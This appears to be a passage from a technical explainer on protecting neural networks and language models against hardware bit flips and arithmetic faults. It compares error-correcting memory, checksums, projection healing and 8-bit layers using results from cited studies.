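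A memory code also doesn't check the multipliers. In the *CREATE* simulations, timing errors in the arithmetic made the agent fail its tasks even with error-free memory, so a severe loss doesn't require faults in stored bits.

Protecting only some of the bits can prevent a collapse if those bits cause most of the harm. In *Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), flipping 10% of the bits reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 18%. Accuracy rose to 93% with selective error correction, which had an overhead of 2.5%, and a correction for the average shift that flips cause in the weights. A less selective scheme with five times the overhead reached 86%. Correcting the average shift alone added 13 points, so most of the recovery came from the choice of bits to protect.

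### A later but steeper decline

An error-correcting code can delay a collapse but also make it steeper. When faults are rare, doubling the bit error rate doubles the number of damaged words but quadruples the number the code can't repair. If a failure requires two flips in the same word, the share of failed copies rises from 10% to 90% when the fault rate increases by a factor of only √22, or about 4.7, compared with 22 in the single-hit model.

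In Ma and Bloom's results, error-correcting memory protected better against small increases in prediction error than against large ones. When the limit was a 5% increase over normal error, it raised the share of wrong bits a network could tolerate by a median factor of 1.62. When the limit was 50%, the factor was only 1.07, and on three of the six datasets the protected network tolerated slightly fewer wrong bits than the unprotected one.

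Ma and Bloom also tested their own protection, *projection healing*, which trains each neuron's weights to follow a simple mathematical pattern. When a weight departs sharply from this pattern, software estimates the correct value from the other weights. It repairs activations in a similar way. The next table, based on their thresholds for five datasets, shows how much the share of wrong bits must grow to raise the prediction error from 5% to 50% above normal. A smaller number means a steeper decline.

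| Quantity predicted | Unprotected | Error-correcting memory | Projection healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test function | 7.1-fold | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Galaxy redshift | 6.1-fold | 4.1-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Momentum of particle jets | 5.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Remaining life of jet engines | 4.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Heat limit in reactor tubes | 8.4-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

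Error-correcting memory made the decline steeper on every dataset in the table. Projection healing mostly moved the whole decline to higher fault rates, so the networks tolerated roughly twice as much damage at both thresholds. However, it raised the fault-free prediction error on the reactor data by 11.8%.

The size of the effect depends on the type of fault. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of particle strikes flip several neighbouring bits, which puts a code that can correct only one bit per word at a disadvantage. The stronger code in *SANAI* worked almost up to its limit of 20% wrong bits, and shows even more clearly how a protected network can fail later and more sharply. Training with faults may behave differently, but the classifier that Stutz and colleagues trained on random flips had not begun to collapse at a bit-flip rate of 1.5%, the highest in their comparison.

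### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Checksums can catch the arithmetic faults that error-correcting memory misses. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of activations, A, by a matrix of weights, W:

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], AW = [19 22; 43 50]

Semicolons separate the rows. Adding up the columns of A gives [4 6], and multiplying this by W gives [62 72]. The columns of the result must have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

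If a fault in the multiplier turns 22 into 86, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72. The difference of 64 reveals the error, and the chip can repeat the calculation. But if the stored weight 8 has already changed to 72, the chip uses the wrong weight to compute both the expected and the actual sum of the second column. Both sums are 456, so the check doesn't detect the error.

With 1,000 rows of activations, the extra row of sums adds about 0.1% to the work of the multiplication. When a language model generates one token for one user, the activation matrix A has a single row, so this form of the check amounts to doing the multiplication twice.

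Huang and colleagues proposed checking only the layers whose output is the same length as their input or shorter, such as the down-projection. These layers account for 30.56% to 32.14% of the matrix work in their three language models. Protecting them removed 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and the task. The harm must be concentrated in these layers, because protecting 31% of the work would remove only about 31% of the loss if every operation contributed equally. Their overhead estimate counts operations but leaves out the extra memory access that the checks need, and memory access often limits the speed of language models.

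These experiments used one fault per trial, so they show where the average loss comes from but not whether checksums would prevent a collapse at high fault rates.

A simpler check is to generate the first token twice and compare the results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this check caught 82.20% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the stored context, so the model could produce the same wrong token both times.

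### 8-bit arithmetic in the down-projections

Changing the number format of a few layers shows how much of the loss comes from the values those layers can produce. Huang and colleagues switched the down-projections in the language model Phi from float16 to 8-bit integers and left the other layers unchanged. They then injected computation faults while the model generated its first token.

| Test | Version | No fault | With a fault | Loss (points) |
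|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | All float16 | 84.00% | 79.35% | 4.65 |
| BoolQ | 8-bit down-projections | 82.93% | 81.74% | 1.19 |
| ARC | All float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 3.44 |
| ARC | 8-bit down-projections | 84.39% | 83.01% | 1.38 |

The change removed about three-quarters of the loss on BoolQ and 60% on ARC, which supports the view that a few very large values cause most of the harm from single faults. But it also lowered fault-free accuracy by about one percentage point. The mixed version is therefore more accurate overall only if faults of this kind affect more than about 31% of answers on BoolQ (1.07/3.46) or about 39% on ARC. Faults are far rarer than this in ordinary use, so the protection would usually reduce accuracy overall.

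### What each protection leaves unsolved

| Protection | What can still cause errors |
|---|---|
| Range limits | Harmful errors inside the normal range, and faults in the final scores |
| Training with random faults | Very large errors, and faults unlike those in training |
| Error-correcting memory | Several flips in one word, and faults in arithmetic |
| Checksums | Weights that were already wrong, and layers without a check |
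| 8-bit integers in some layers | Large errors in the remaining floating-point layers, and many small errors adding up |

Some of these protections cover each other's gaps. Error-correcting memory can repair a stored weight that a checksum would miss, and a checksum can detect a wrong product that the memory code does not check. Fault training could handle the small errors that range limits let through, but Xie and colleagues consider fault-aware fine-tuning prohibitively resource-intensive for language models. The largest of the fault-trained language models discussed earlier had fewer than a billion weights.

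The tests support different causes for different networks. In bfloat16 language models, preventing large changes in value raised the fault rate at which accuracy collapsed by a factor of about 1,000, so those changes were the main cause of the early failure. In 8-bit networks, capping values hardly helped, but training that spread the work over more weights helped a lot. This suggests that small errors add up until the network's redundancy runs out.

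The role of amplification is harder to isolate because Ranger limits both the original error and its growth in later layers, and either effect could explain its success. An experiment could compare capping values only at the layer with the fault, only at later layers, and at every layer. If capping only the layer with the fault worked as well as capping every layer, the size of the original error would explain the harm. If errors that started within the normal range still grew large enough to make the answer wrong, and caps at later layers prevented this, amplification would have to be part of the cause.
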